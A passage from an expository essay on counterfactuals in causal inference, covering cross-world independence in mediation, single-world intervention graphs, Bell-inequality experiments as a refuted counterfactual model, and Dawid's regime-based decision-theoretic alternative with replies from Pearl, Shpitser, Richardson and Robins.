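- **Highest possible figure.** All 40 who would recover awake are among the 75 who would not nap, and all 25 who would nap are among the 80 who would recover with a nap. Then 40 + 25 = 65 people recover.
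- **Lowest possible figure.** The 40 include all 25 nappers, which leaves only 15 of the 75. The 80 include all 75 who would not nap, which leaves only 5 of the 25. Then 15 + 5 = 20 people recover.

Subtracting the 30 who recover without the tablet gives a natural direct effect somewhere between −10 and 35 points. A larger trial of the same kind could not narrow this range.

Here is one way the assumption could fail. Suppose half the participants are light sleepers, who never nap without the tablet, while half of the others nap without it. With the tablet, half of each group naps. Without the tablet, both groups recover at the same rates, 20% if they stay awake and 60% if they nap. With the tablet, 80% of light sleepers recover whether they nap or not, while 80% of the others recover if they nap and none do if they stay awake. These figures reproduce every number in the table. But all the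 extra naps are among light sleepers, who recover at the same rate with or without a nap once they have taken the tablet. So none of the effect passes through naps, and the natural direct effect is 30 points instead of 20.

Researchers could discover the problem by recording who was a light sleeper, but some other unrecorded trait could cause it again among light sleepers and among other people. In defence of the formula, such a trait has to be quite peculiar, because it must affect napping only when people don't take the tablet and recovery only when they do. If it affected both among people who took the tablet, the second trial could expose it. The independence assumption may therefore often be reasonable, but it rests on judgement about how bodies work, not on the trials.

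### 19 free numbers or 123

Two classes of model give different answers here. In the structural models that Pearl's followers typically use, each variable has its own background factors, and the factors behind different variables are independent. M0 is therefore independent of Y(1, m), and the answer is 20 points. A broader class, which Robins proposed in 1986, assumes independence only among quantities that belong to the same world. In that class the answer is a range, from −10 to 35 points.

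Wang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Robins and Richardson, count how much more the narrower class assumes. Suppose we record, as yes or no, whether a headache is severe, whether the person takes aspirin, and whether the person recovers. A full description of a person then has seven entries: whether the headache is severe, whether the person would take aspirin for a mild headache and for a severe one, and whether they would recover under each of the four combinations of severity and aspirin. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible descriptions. Their shares of the population must add up to 100%, so 127 of the shares can vary freely.

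Assuming no unmeasured confounding reduces the 127 free parameters to 123. Assuming independent background factors reduces them to 19 (1 for severity, 3 for the two choices and 15 for the four outcomes), which adds 104 constraints. Researchers can estimate the average effect of aspirin without them. For example, the extra constraints require that whether you would take aspirin for a severe headache is unrelated to whether you would recover from a mild one. Most of them relate what would happen in incompatible worlds, and randomising the treatment would not make them testable.

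Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, object that assuming that background factors are independent lets researchers calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the same variables could estimate. They think this separates causal inference from experiment. The objection is convincing against a researcher who reports the 20 points as a trial finding, but less so against one who reports the range and adds that the figure is 20 points if the two worlds are independent.

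### Graphs confined to one world

In 2013 Richardson and Robins introduced *single-world intervention graphs*, diagrams that cannot express cross-world assumptions. The graph for aspirin starts from an ordinary causal diagram with arrows from severity to aspirin and from both severity and aspirin to recovery.

1. Split aspirin into two halves. One half is the choice the person would naturally make, and it keeps the incoming arrow from severity. The other half is the value that researchers impose, and it keeps the outgoing arrow to recovery.
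2. Relabel everything downstream of the imposed value as a potential outcome. Recovery becomes Y(a), where a is 0 or 1.

In the new graph, the only path between the natural choice and Y(a) goes through severity. So among people with equally severe headaches, the choice is unrelated to Y(a). Researchers need this condition, called ignorability, to estimate the average effect.

The imposed value is either 0 or 1, so Y0 and Y1 never appear in the same graph. For the night-time tablet, the graph with a = 1 contains M1 and Y(1, m) but not M0. A researcher using these graphs cannot state the assumption behind the mediation formula, let alone rely on it by accident. (How closely the graphs match Dawid's own diagrams became the subject of a later exchange.)

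The graphs do allow researchers to ask how people who decline aspirin would fare if they took it, a question that Bareinboim and colleagues place on the third level. The graphs can express it because they show the natural choice together with the outcome under an imposed treatment. Pearl's do-notation cannot, since the question combines what people actually chose with what would happen under a different choice. Researchers can answer it by learning each person's choice and then overriding it. So experiments can test some third-level claims, but not all.

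### Taking the nicotine out

Researchers can sometimes turn a cross-world question into a single-world one by splitting the treatment into parts. The standard example is smoking. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the cigarette affects heart attacks but not blood pressure. To find the natural direct effect of smoking, researchers need to know how smokers would do if their blood pressure were what it would have been had they not smoked. Under these assumptions, they would do as they would if they smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. Researchers could in principle hand out such cigarettes and count the heart attacks.

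Researchers could do the same with the night-time tablet, if its drowsiness comes from a sedative added to the aspirin, by giving people the aspirin alone. The mediation formula predicts that 50% will recover, but in the population with light sleepers 60% will. This trial could therefore refute the cross-world independence that no trial of the whole tablet could test.

In *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen generalise the link between kinds of intervention and kinds of model. One type of intervention in their hierarchy corresponds to the questions that Robins's single-world models can answer, and another to the questions, including those about mediation, that require assuming independent background factors.

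Splitting the treatment assumes that the sedative is the only part of the tablet that affects naps, and that it affects headaches only through naps. Researchers can check the first assumption by comparing how often people nap on plain aspirin and on nothing. But the two rates could match even if the assumption were false, because plain aspirin might keep some people awake and put equally many others to sleep. Many treatments also have no part to remove. If plain aspirin itself made people sleepy, nobody would know how to make a version that relieved pain in the same way without the sleepiness.

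### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which third-level quantities researchers could measure directly. They call a joint distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions would let researchers measure all its variables together on a single unit, whichever model consistent with the assumed causal diagram is true. A distribution can be identifiable without being realizable.

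In ordinary experiments, researchers pick units at random, measure them and randomise causes. Raghavan and Bareinboim add *counterfactual randomisation*, in which researchers change the value of a cause that particular mechanisms receive, without erasing the value the cause would naturally have had. They describe two ways of doing this.

The simpler way is to find out what people intend before randomising them. Researchers could, for example, ask trial participants whether they would choose aspirin. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which researchers interrupt someone who is about to carry out a choice and record that choice as the intention.

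The other way is to intercept the information that a mechanism receives. Raghavan and Bareinboim's example is software that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain colours of car. Colour might also matter indirectly, if pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car in ways that change its speed. The auditors want the natural direct effect: would the software ticket more cars if they looked red to it but moved as blue cars do? They film blue cars and use video-editing tools to turn them red before the software sees the footage. Everyone on the road has reacted to a blue car, and only the software sees a red one. If it tickets 10% of blue cars in the original footage and 16% in the recoloured footage, the direct effect is 6 points. (The percentages are invented.)

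This trial directly measures the effect that we would otherwise have to infer with the mediation formula. It assumes that the software learns about colour only from the pixels and that the editing adds no other feature that the software reacts to.

Raghavan and Bareinboim's method is limited by their assumption that a unit can go through each mechanism only once. Even if an antidote reversed a drug's effect, the patient might have developed a tolerance, and would then count as a new unit with unknown characteristics. Holland's fundamental problem follows as a special case. They quote Dawid's 2000 remark that nobody can ever observe counterfactuals or check assumptions about them. Their results show that the remark is too sweeping for intentions and direct effects, but it still holds for the pair of outcomes he mainly objected to.

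The one-pass rule fits patients better than software. If the ticketing program always gives the same answer to the same footage, auditors can run it on a red and a blue version of each clip. They can count the cars it would ticket only if they were red, which is the same kind of quantity as the share of people whom aspirin helps. As with Ohm's law, both outcomes are observable because the system responds the same way each time.

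In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim appeal to Popper and use these results to divide the third level. They hold that an assumption is falsifiable only if researchers could sample from the distributions it concerns. They add two steps between doing and imagining. At the lower step, everything a cause influences receives the same changed value, as when researchers override a person's choice of aspirin. At the higher step, different effects can receive different values, as when drivers see a blue car and the software sees a red one. Distributions that contain two versions of the same variable, such as recovery with aspirin and recovery without it, lie beyond both steps. Models that assume more can answer more questions but are harder to refute.

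Whether such claims can be tested depends on what researchers are able to do. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study how a decision-maker should explore when some counterfactual actions are available, and they explicitly list the capabilities required. They note that a quantity may have an exact mathematical definition even though nobody has an experiment that measures it.

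### Compliers and can openers

Some methods use the unobservable pair to define a group of people. In the trial where 20% of the aspirin group left the tablet in the packet, the effect was 35 points among *compliers*, the people who would take the treatment if assigned to it and would not take it otherwise. Whether someone is a complier therefore depends on what they would do in two worlds. Groups defined by such pairs are called *principal strata*.

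Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, doubt that groups such as compliers usually exist. They use two stories to show when it makes sense to talk about compliers. In the economist's story, people have settled preferences and always choose the option they like best, so with enough information about someone's preferences, we could tell before the trial whether that person is a complier. In the psychologist's story, people often fail to do what they said they would do, and their behaviour depends partly on chance. There is then no fact before the trial about who is a complier, so there is no group of compliers whose treatment effect could be estimated.

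The 35-point figure can still be interpreted under the psychologist's story, but its meaning changes. Suppose each person offered a tablet has only a probability of taking it, and the chance events that decide whether they do are unrelated to the headache. The 28-point difference between the two groups is then the average, over everyone, of this probability times the effect of taking the tablet. Dividing by the average probability of 80% gives 35 points, which is the average effect with each person weighted by their probability of taking the tablet. This interpretation does not require anyone to be a complier.

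Whether this rescue works depends on the study. Dawid and Didelez discuss research that uses a gene as an instrument for something like body weight. Often the recorded gene doesn't affect weight itself but tends to be inherited with one that does. Changing the recorded gene would then change nobody's weight, so there are no compliers. Other instrumental methods can still use the gene's association with weight.

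Even when a principal stratum exists, the effect within it may not answer the researcher's question. Robins, Rotnitzky and Vansteelandt imagine a psychiatrist who believes that tense, controlling people are more likely to die in hospital after a car accident because they cannot bear the loss of control. To separate this from any effect of personality on having accidents, the psychiatrist might look only at people who would have an accident whether they were tense or relaxed. Even if tense people in this group die more often, the psychiatrist could still be wrong, because tense people may avoid all but the worst head-on collisions while relaxed people have many minor ones.

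Recording the severity and type of each accident would remove this ambiguity, but the stratum would then include only people who would have exactly the same accident with either personality, and there may be no such people. Robins and colleagues therefore preferred controlled and natural direct effects, defined with detailed accident records, for questions about how a cause works, even though the natural direct effect involves two incompatible worlds. They acknowledged that identifying any of these effects requires strong additional assumptions.

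## Bell experiments: a counterfactual model that was refuted

The two recovery rates from an aspirin trial always fit some joint distribution of Y0 and Y1. Experiments in quantum physics have produced results that no such distribution fits, if two further assumptions hold. John Bell published the argument behind this result in 1964, and *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem* (Gill, 2012) restates it for statisticians in terms of potential outcomes and randomisation.

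### Four results, two of them seen

A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, two experimenters who work far apart. Each has a measuring device with two settings. For every pair of particles, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin to choose a setting, and each device then shows +1 or −1. Let A and A′ be the results Alice would get with her first and second settings, and let B and B′ be Bob's. Each run shows only one of Alice's results and one of Bob's. The pair of particles corresponds to a patient, and the settings to treatments.

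Gill's version of the argument needs three assumptions:

- *Counterfactual definiteness* is the assumption that all four results have a value in every run, whether or not anyone measures them.
- *Locality* is the assumption that Alice's results do not depend on Bob's setting, or his on hers. The aspirin trial needed a similar assumption, that one person's tablet does not affect another person's headache.
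- *Freedom* is the assumption that the coin tosses are unrelated to the four values. Randomised trials rely on it too, under the name ignorability.

For any single run, we can combine the four results like this:

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Since A and A′ are each 1 or −1, the total is always 2 or −2, so its average over many runs cannot exceed 2.

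Researchers can't calculate the total for a single run, because they observe only one of the four products in each run. But freedom implies that the runs in which Alice and Bob measured A and B are a fair sample of all the runs, and likewise for the other three combinations. So researchers can estimate the average total by adding three of the observed averages and subtracting the fourth. The result, S, should be at most 2, apart from sampling error. This is the CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969. Quantum theory predicts that with suitable particles and settings S is 2√2, or about 2.83, which is the highest value the theory allows.

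### A pair that must both agree and disagree

The prediction of 2.83 corresponds to these shares of runs in which Alice and Bob get the same result:

| | Bob's first setting (B) | Bob's second setting (B′) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's first setting (A)** | 85% | 85% |
| **Alice's second setting (A′)** | 85% | 15% |

According to the first column, A differs from B in 15% of runs, and so does A′. A and A′ can differ from each other only if one of them differs from B, so they are equal in at least 70% of runs. According to the second column, A usually equals B′ and A′ is usually the opposite of B′. By the same reasoning, A and A′ are opposite in at least 70% of runs, which contradicts the first result.

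A and A′ are a cross-world pair, like Y0 and Y1, so we never observe them together. The contradiction arises because we observe each of them with B in some runs and with B′ in others. Locality lets us combine these runs, since it implies that A and A′ do not change when Bob changes his setting.

The minus sign in S could go in front of any of the four products, and S has a lower limit of −2 and an upper limit of 2, so there are eight inequalities. Any joint distribution of all four results satisfies them. The philosopher Arthur Fine proved the converse: if the data satisfy all eight, and the percentages on each side do not depend on the setting chosen on the other, then some joint distribution of A, A′, B and B′ reproduces the data. The inequalities therefore test exactly whether a joint distribution exists. *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (Halliwell, 2014) gives a proof that starts from a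 general formula for the joint distribution. The data fix some of the numbers in the formula, and Halliwell shows that the rest can be chosen so that no probability is negative.

### From Innsbruck to Delft and Zurich

In a 1998 experiment in Innsbruck, S was 2.73. Gill calculated that a value that high would have a probability of less than one in a trillion if the three assumptions were true and the experiment had recorded every pair. But only 1 in 20 of the particles detected on one side had a detected partner on the other.

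The missing particles can bias the results, just as patients who drop out can bias a trial. Suppose each pair leaves the source with results suited to one combination of settings, and each particle registers only if it meets the setting that suits it. Then a quarter of the pairs register on both sides, and those pairs can show any correlations without violating locality. Physicists call this the detection loophole. The locality loophole arises if the two sides are too close together or the measurements too slow, because a signal could then carry Alice's setting to Bob's particle in time to affect his result.

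Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They used single electrons in two diamonds, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart on the Delft University of Technology campus. Each electron emitted a photon, and the two photons travelled to a third laboratory in between. A particular pattern of detections there showed that the electrons were *entangled*, the state in which quantum theory predicts correlations that break the inequality. A trial counted only if this pattern occurred, and every trial that counted gave a result on both sides, so no data were missing.

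Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the two diamonds. Choosing a setting at random and reading the electron took at most 4.18 microseconds, so no signal about one side's setting could have reached the other side before the readout there ended.

The signal came about once an hour, and in 220 hours the team collected 245 trials. They found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. If the three assumptions were true, the probability of a violation at least this large was 0.039, even if the devices could depend on everything that had happened in earlier trials. That is fairly weak evidence by the standards of physics. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (Hensen, Kalb and colleagues, 2016) reports another 300 trials, in which the team mixed the random settings with bits extracted from tweets and found S = 2.35. The probability for the two runs together was 0.017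 if they are treated as two tests and 0.008 if they are treated as one.

Storz, Schär and colleagues obtained far stronger evidence at ETH Zurich (*Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, 2023). They linked two superconducting circuits through a 30-metre cooled tube and finished each trial about 2 nanoseconds before light could have crossed from one side to the other. In more than a million trials, S was 2.0747 (standard error 0.0033). The violation was smaller than in Delft, but the probability of getting it under the three assumptions was below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

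### Interference between treatments

Robins, VanderWeele and Gill (2012), in *A proof of Bell's inequality in quantum mechanics using causal interactions*, derived a similar result with methods that epidemiologists use to test whether two causes interact. They treat the two settings as two treatments given to one unit, the pair of particles. Locality is then the assumption of no interference, meaning that the treatment of one particle does not affect the outcome of the other.

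Their proof uses three directions of measurement, left, middle and right, which we can set 60 degrees apart. Quantum theory predicts that two entangled particles always give opposite results when measured in the same direction. It also predicts that their results match 25% of the time when the particles are measured in neighbouring directions, and 75% of the time when one is measured left and the other right.

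Take a pair that would agree if we measured the first particle on the left and the second on the right. Without interference, the first particle's middle result is either the same as this shared result or the opposite.

1. If it is equal, the pair would also agree with the first particle measured in the middle and the second on the right.
2. If it is the opposite, the second particle's middle result must equal the shared result, so the pair would agree with the first measured on the left and the second in the middle.

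Every pair that agrees in the outer directions would therefore also agree in at least one of the two combinations of neighbouring directions. Pairs agree in each of these 25% of the time, so they could agree in the outer directions at most 50% of the time, not 75%.

Robins and colleagues add that the inequality still holds if each particle has a probability of each result instead of a fixed result, as long as those probabilities do not depend on the distant setting and nothing else connects the two results.

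### Which assumption to give up

The experiments refute the assumptions taken together but do not show which one is false, as in Duhem's problem. *Questioning the reasonableness of the quantum nonlocality debate* (2026) lists as a fallacy the claim that the experiments prove counterfactual definiteness false.

One option is to give up locality. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, hidden variables determine the result of every measurement, but the setting of one device affects results at the other, however far away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) cites this theory as a counterexample to the common belief that Bell ruled out hidden variables altogether. The drawback is that nobody can use the influence to send a message. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (2012) argues that causal explanations of the violations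 require fine-tuning, meaning that the influences have to balance so exactly that they never show up in the results on one side alone.

Another option is to give up freedom and suppose that some event in the distant past determined both the settings and the particles' results. In 2016, about 100,000 volunteers chose the settings for 13 experiments around the world (*The road of quantum entanglement*, 2026), but a common past could in principle have shaped their choices too. Storz and colleagues accept that no experiment can entirely avoid assumptions of this kind. Gill replies that abandoning freedom means abandoning science. Anyone who gives it up for particles has to explain why we should trust random assignment in a drug trial. Hance (2019) proposes a related way out, in which the laws of nature allow only some counterfactual scenarios.

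Gill gives up definiteness. He holds that quantum randomness is fundamental and that measurements nobody made have no results. The Copenhagen school similarly holds that we cannot even ask whether one measurement affected the result of the other. In the Many Worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, so there is no single result, and Gill counts this as an even stronger rejection of definiteness.

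*Causality, Bell's theorem, and Ontic Definiteness* (2011) disputes that definiteness is a separate assumption that one can drop. It endorses Travis Norsen's argument that definiteness follows from locality, so that rejecting definiteness means rejecting locality. When both particles are measured in the same direction, Alice can predict Bob's result with certainty from her own. If locality holds, nothing on her side can influence his particle, so his result must already have been settled.

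*A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023) traces much of this disagreement to two meanings of locality. Bell's 1964 version implies his inequality only together with determinism. In 1976 he used a stronger version, *local causality*, which roughly requires that common causes in the past fully explain any correlation between distant results. This version implies the inequality without determinism. So someone who keeps locality in Gill's way must accept that some correlations have no such explanation.

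### What carries over to a headache

Defenders of counterfactuals can point out that these experiments refuted a prediction derived from a joint distribution over unperformed measurements, despite Dawid's remark that nobody can check assumptions about counterfactuals. Dawid can reply that local causality concerns only the probabilities of observable results, so a physicist can state the whole refutation without counterfactuals. Lambare and Franco (2020), in *A Note on Bell's Theorem Logical Consistency*, derive the inequality that way and make a complaint much like Dawid's, that counterfactual definiteness is unnecessary and incompatible with falsifiability.

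The experiments also do not show that a person with a headache lacks a definite Y0. Pearl had already acknowledged that quantum phenomena might conflict with his deterministic models, and Gill expects definiteness to emerge in everyday life even though it is not a basic principle of physics.

The aspirin trial also lacks the joint observations that made the refutation possible. It gives one recovery rate for Y0 and another for Y1, but never observes either together with a third quantity that they share. Even in Bell's set-up, data that satisfy the inequalities can leave the relation between A and A′ open. If Alice's results were unrelated to Bob's at every setting, the data would look the same whether A and A′ were always equal or always opposite, just as Models A and B fit the same data.

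Researchers could link Y0 and Y1 in a similar way by studying identical twins who have headaches at the same time, in separate hospitals. Suppose that when neither twin takes aspirin, exactly one of them recovers in 10% of pairs. In other pairs, a coin decides which twin takes aspirin, and in 20% of those only the untreated twin recovers. The untreated twin's outcome stands in for the treated twin's Y0. Because the coin is equally likely to pick either twin, this substitute wrongly indicates recovery in at most 5% of pairs and wrongly indicates no recovery in at most 5%. If every twin has a definite Y0 and Y1, and neither twin's treatment affects the other, aspirin harms between 15% and 25% of these people.

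That would refute both Model A (no harm) and Model B (30% harmed).

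## Whether causal inference can do without counterfactuals

Dawid objected to pairing Y0 with Y1 on two grounds. Some conclusions depend on the pairing, which nobody can check, and the others do not need it. The second objection is convincing only if researchers can reach those other conclusions by a different method. In 2000 Dawid presented such a method only for controlled experiments. He later extended it to studies in which people choose their own treatment, and in 2021 he set out its foundations in detail.

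### One outcome and three regimes

Dawid starts with a person deciding whether to take aspirin. That person needs two probability distributions for the headache, one if they take aspirin and one if they don't. Both are distributions of a single outcome, Y, rather than of two potential outcomes, Y0 and Y1. Dawid describes most causal inference as "assisted decision making", in which we use other people's results to work out the two distributions.

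Those results often come from people who chose their own treatment, so Dawid distinguishes *regimes*, the circumstances under which a treatment comes about. Researchers may impose aspirin on everyone, withhold it from everyone, or let people choose. The trial and the survey described earlier provide figures for all three regimes.

| Regime | Share who take aspirin | Recover among takers | Recover among non-takers | Recover overall |
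|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | 100% | 60% | – | 60% |
| Withheld | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| Chosen | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

F stands for the regime. It works like a parameter in an ordinary statistical model, whose value picks out one distribution from several. The regime has no probability distribution, so F is not a random variable.

A causal claim then says that some distribution is the same in different regimes. If T is the treatment a person receives, the claim that there is no confounding becomes:

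Y ⊥⊥ F | T

This means that once we know whether a person took aspirin, learning the regime makes no difference to their chance of recovery. We can refute this claim by comparing frequencies. Among people who took aspirin, 60% recovered when researchers imposed it and 90% when people chose it, so the claim is false here. The claim that aspirin has no effect is Y ⊥⊥ F, which means that the overall recovery rate is the same in all three regimes. The rates are 60%, 30% and 70%, so that claim is false too.

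A researcher who has only the survey cannot make these comparisons. Dawid concedes that observational data alone cannot test any assumption that connects regimes, so the researcher has to argue for it. Someone could test the assumption by running the trial, but no trial of this kind would show how Y0 and Y1 are jointly distributed.

### Whose headaches count

Even a perfect trial only provides data on other people's headaches, so Dawid uses *exchangeability*, a concept from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, to apply the results to a new case. Ann regards a set of headaches as exchangeable if shuffling the names attached to them would not change what she expects. De Finetti proved that someone who judges an endless series of outcomes exchangeable can treat them as independent draws from one unknown distribution, which can be estimated from a large group of cases. So if Ann would regard her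 headache, once she had taken aspirin, as exchangeable with those of the aspirin takers in the trial, she can use their recovery rate as her probability of recovering if she takes aspirin.

Ann's judgement depends on what she knows. In Dawid's example, evening headaches tend to last longer than morning ones. Ann can reasonably treat them as exchangeable if she doesn't know which are which, but not if she does. If her own headache is unusually severe, she should compare it with other severe ones. She could also use her own past headaches, which might give a different and more relevant figure. Dawid accepts that, on this view, there is no objective distribution for researchers to uncover.

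Dawid's approach still relies on untested judgements. He points out that a trial restricted to men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches may not apply to a woman of 20 with a severe one, and that arguments for extending such results are usually somewhat speculative. But researchers could test whether the results extend to young women with severe headaches by recruiting them for a trial.

### The treatment a person would have chosen

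Suppose people with evening headaches are more likely to take aspirin. Ann may regard all the headaches in the survey as exchangeable until she learns who took aspirin, which is a clue to who had an evening headache.

In 2021 Dawid represented this with a variable called *intention to treat*, the treatment that a person chooses, or that someone selects for them, before anyone applies a treatment. In the survey, people always receive the treatment they intended. In a trial, someone who would have declined aspirin may have to take it. Because the intention comes first, Dawid assumes that it has the same distribution in every regime. He can then argue that there is no confounding:

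1. People who chose aspirin and took it recover at the same rate as would-be choosers on whom researchers impose it. Dawid calls this *distributional consistency*.
2. When researchers impose aspirin, would-be choosers and would-be decliners recover at the same rate, which is therefore everyone's rate. This is his version of ignorability.
3. So people who chose aspirin recover at the same rate as everyone in the imposed regime. A similar argument applies to people who go without aspirin.

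The second step fails in our example. When researchers impose aspirin, 90% of those who would have chosen it recover, but only 30% of those who would have declined it do. Researchers could not learn this from the survey alone, because it includes no decliners who took aspirin. Dawid thinks the most convincing reason to accept ignorability is that a randomising device assigned the treatment. After making the argument, he drops the intention from the model and keeps only the regimes.

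Some of these assumptions are weaker than the usual ones. Distributional consistency requires only that two groups have the same distribution of outcomes, not that each person's outcome is the same however they came to take the tablet. Dawid also weakens the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. If Ben's headache depends on whether his roommate takes aspirin, "Ben's outcome with aspirin" is not a single value, so Y1 is not well defined. Dawid assumes only that the distribution of Ben's outcome depends on Ben's treatment alone, an assumption that would be false here but would still have a clear meaning.

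### What researchers can recover

In this approach, the average effect is the recovery rate in the regime where treatment is imposed minus the rate in the regime where it is withheld, which is 60% − 30% = 30 percentage points. This definition doesn't refer to individual effects, so Dawid thinks users of potential outcomes created Holland's fundamental problem for themselves.

Researchers can also adjust for confounders. Suppose that half of the people in another survey have mild headaches and half have severe ones.

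| Headache | Take aspirin | Recover with aspirin | Recover without aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Of every 100 people, 50 take aspirin, and 24 of those recover (48%). Of the other 50, 21 recover (42%). Aspirin seems to add only 6 points because most of the takers have severe headaches. Correcting for this requires two assumptions. The mix of mild and severe headaches must be the same in every regime. Among people with equally severe headaches who receive the same treatment, the recovery rate must also be the same in every regime. The recovery rate with aspirin imposed is then the average of 80% and 40%, which is 60%, and the rate with aspirin withheld is the average of 50% and 10%, which is 30%. The effect is therefore 30 points, as in the trial. Dawid calls a variable that meets both conditions a *sufficient covariate*. A trial that recorded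 severity could refute either condition.

The *effect of treatment on the treated* looks harder to define without counterfactuals. It is normally the average of Y1 − Y0 among people who chose the treatment, and nobody observes their Y0. Sara Geneletti and Dawid found a formula that uses only regimes. In the original survey, it gives:

(70% − 30%) ÷ 50% = 80 points

When people can choose whether to take aspirin, 50% take it and 70% of the whole group recover. When researchers withhold it, 30% recover. People who decline aspirin go without it in both regimes, so if they do equally well whether or not it is available, the 40-point difference must come entirely from the half who take it. The formula also applies to policy. Making aspirin available to people who had none would add 40 recoveries per 100 people, or 0.8 for each person who took it.

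### Bounds when people do not comply

In the trial where some people did not take the tablet, the average effect was between 18 and 38 points. In 1997 Balke and Pearl refined earlier limits on effects in trials with imperfect compliance. They assumed that each person's background factors completely determined both whether the person took the treatment and the outcome. Dawid showed in 2003 that the limits could be derived without this assumption.

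The headache trial shows why, since the only unknown behind its limits was the recovery rate that the 20% of people who left the tablet in the packet would have had if researchers had made them take it. That rate describes a group under one regime, and it must be between 0 and 100% whether the people in the group have fixed outcomes or only chances of recovery.

Pearl had remarked that the populations at such limits consist of deterministic people. At 18 points, none of the 20 has any chance of recovering with aspirin, and at 38 points, all of them are certain to. Even at these limits, the 80 people who took the tablet need not be deterministic, because each might have had a 60% chance of recovering.

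The limits are reached with deterministic people because chances cannot go below 0 or above 100%. Someone who does not believe in deterministic people gets practically the same limits. If each of the 20 people had a 0.1% chance of recovering with aspirin instead of none, the effect would be 18.02 points. The range would narrow noticeably only under a stronger assumption, such as that everyone's chance is between 10% and 90%, which would give 20 to 36 points. The trial does not support that assumption, because these 20 people never took aspirin. Pearl's remark is therefore not evidence that real patients are deterministic.

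### Shpitser's challenge

Several researchers responded to Dawid's 2021 article in the *Journal of Causal Inference*. In *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, Shpitser (2022) doubted that causal inference is mainly about helping people decide, because many studies aim to establish that one thing affects another and influence policy only as part of a large body of research. Dawid replied that this was a fair point but applied equally to other frameworks. He added that to apply any study's findings elsewhere, researchers typically have to assume that some distribution is the same in both settings, and that his approach was designed to express such assumptions.

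Shpitser also asked why the approach relied on diagrams with arrows. Dawid answered that it did not, because researchers can make every deduction with the algebra of independence, though diagrams are easier to follow when available.

Suppose that aspirin relieves headaches only by reducing inflammation, which researchers measure. Headache severity, which nobody recorded, affects who takes aspirin and who recovers but has no direct effect on inflammation. Half of the people in a survey take aspirin.

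| Group | Inflammation falls | Recover if it falls | Recover if it does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takers | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Non-takers | 20% | 90% | 50% |

Overall, 62% of takers recover, compared with 58% of non-takers, a gap of only 4 points. Researchers cannot adjust for severity, but they can use the *front-door formula*. They first average the recovery rates of takers and non-takers, which gives 80% for people whose inflammation falls and 40% for people whose inflammation does not. They then weight these two rates by how often inflammation falls with and without aspirin:

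- With aspirin imposed: 80% × 80% + 20% × 40% = 72%
- With aspirin withheld: 20% × 80% + 80% × 40% = 48%

The effect is 24 points. The usual proof of the formula imagines researchers setting people's inflammation directly, though they may not know how to do that. Shpitser proved it with interventions on aspirin alone, using the intention-to-treat variable and leaving out severity. Dawid gave another proof that uses severity and leaves out the intention. His assumptions are all about what stays the same across regimes:

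- Severity has the same distribution in every regime.
- Whether inflammation falls depends only on whether the person takes aspirin.
- Recovery depends only on severity and inflammation.

Dawid considered the choice between the proofs a matter of taste. Neither proof uses a pair of potential outcomes, and both require fewer hypothetical interventions than the usual proof.

### Pearl's question about where the assumptions come from

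Pearl accepted that researchers could use regimes to answer questions about the effects of interventions, including in trials with imperfect compliance. He had used a variable with the same three regimes in the early 1990s, but soon gave it up because it added nothing to a causal diagram. He also said that researchers who use only regimes can't ask how probable it is that aspirin caused a recovery, and have to give up much of the analysis of how treatments work.

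His main objection was that assumptions about regimes have to come from causal knowledge. A survey may show that severity, aspirin and recovery are all related. A diagram in which severity influences who takes aspirin fits that survey just as well as one with all the arrows reversed. But severity keeps the same distribution when researchers impose aspirin only if the arrow runs from severity to aspirin, so researchers have to know which way it runs before they write down Dawid's assumptions.

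Pearl thinks people store causal knowledge, such as the fact that roosters do not cause the sunrise, as a picture of which variables "listen to" which others. After working with Dawid's notation for 37 years, he still could not be sure that his list of independence statements was complete.

Pearl is probably right about how people think, but that is a reason to draw arrows, not to give each person a Y0 and a Y1. Dawid never claimed that survey data could supply the assumptions, and a trial could test the assumption about severity by showing whether aspirin changes it. Pearl's example of the moon causing the tides is harder for Dawid, because nobody can intervene on the moon and he deliberately leaves such causes out of his account.

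### The rigged trial

Richardson and Robins welcomed the intention-to-treat variable because it brought "stronger ontological commitments" than Dawid's earlier theory. The earlier theory had only outcomes in each regime, while the new one also includes the treatment each person would have received if researchers had not intervened. Richardson and Robins used an example to argue that Dawid could not do without this variable.

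A company that makes dietary supplements finds in a survey that people who take its product have lower cholesterol. It hires a testing firm to run a trial and makes clear that future business depends on confirming the result. The firm alters the software that measures cholesterol so that the trial matches the survey. To add some figures, suppose that both studies record low cholesterol in 70% of takers and 50% of non-takers, although the supplement does nothing. The rates are then the same in every regime, so the claim of no confounding passes the test.

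If the firm had recorded what people would have chosen, it could have detected the problem. Among people made to take the supplement, those who would have chosen it anyway would have had better results because they lead healthier lives.

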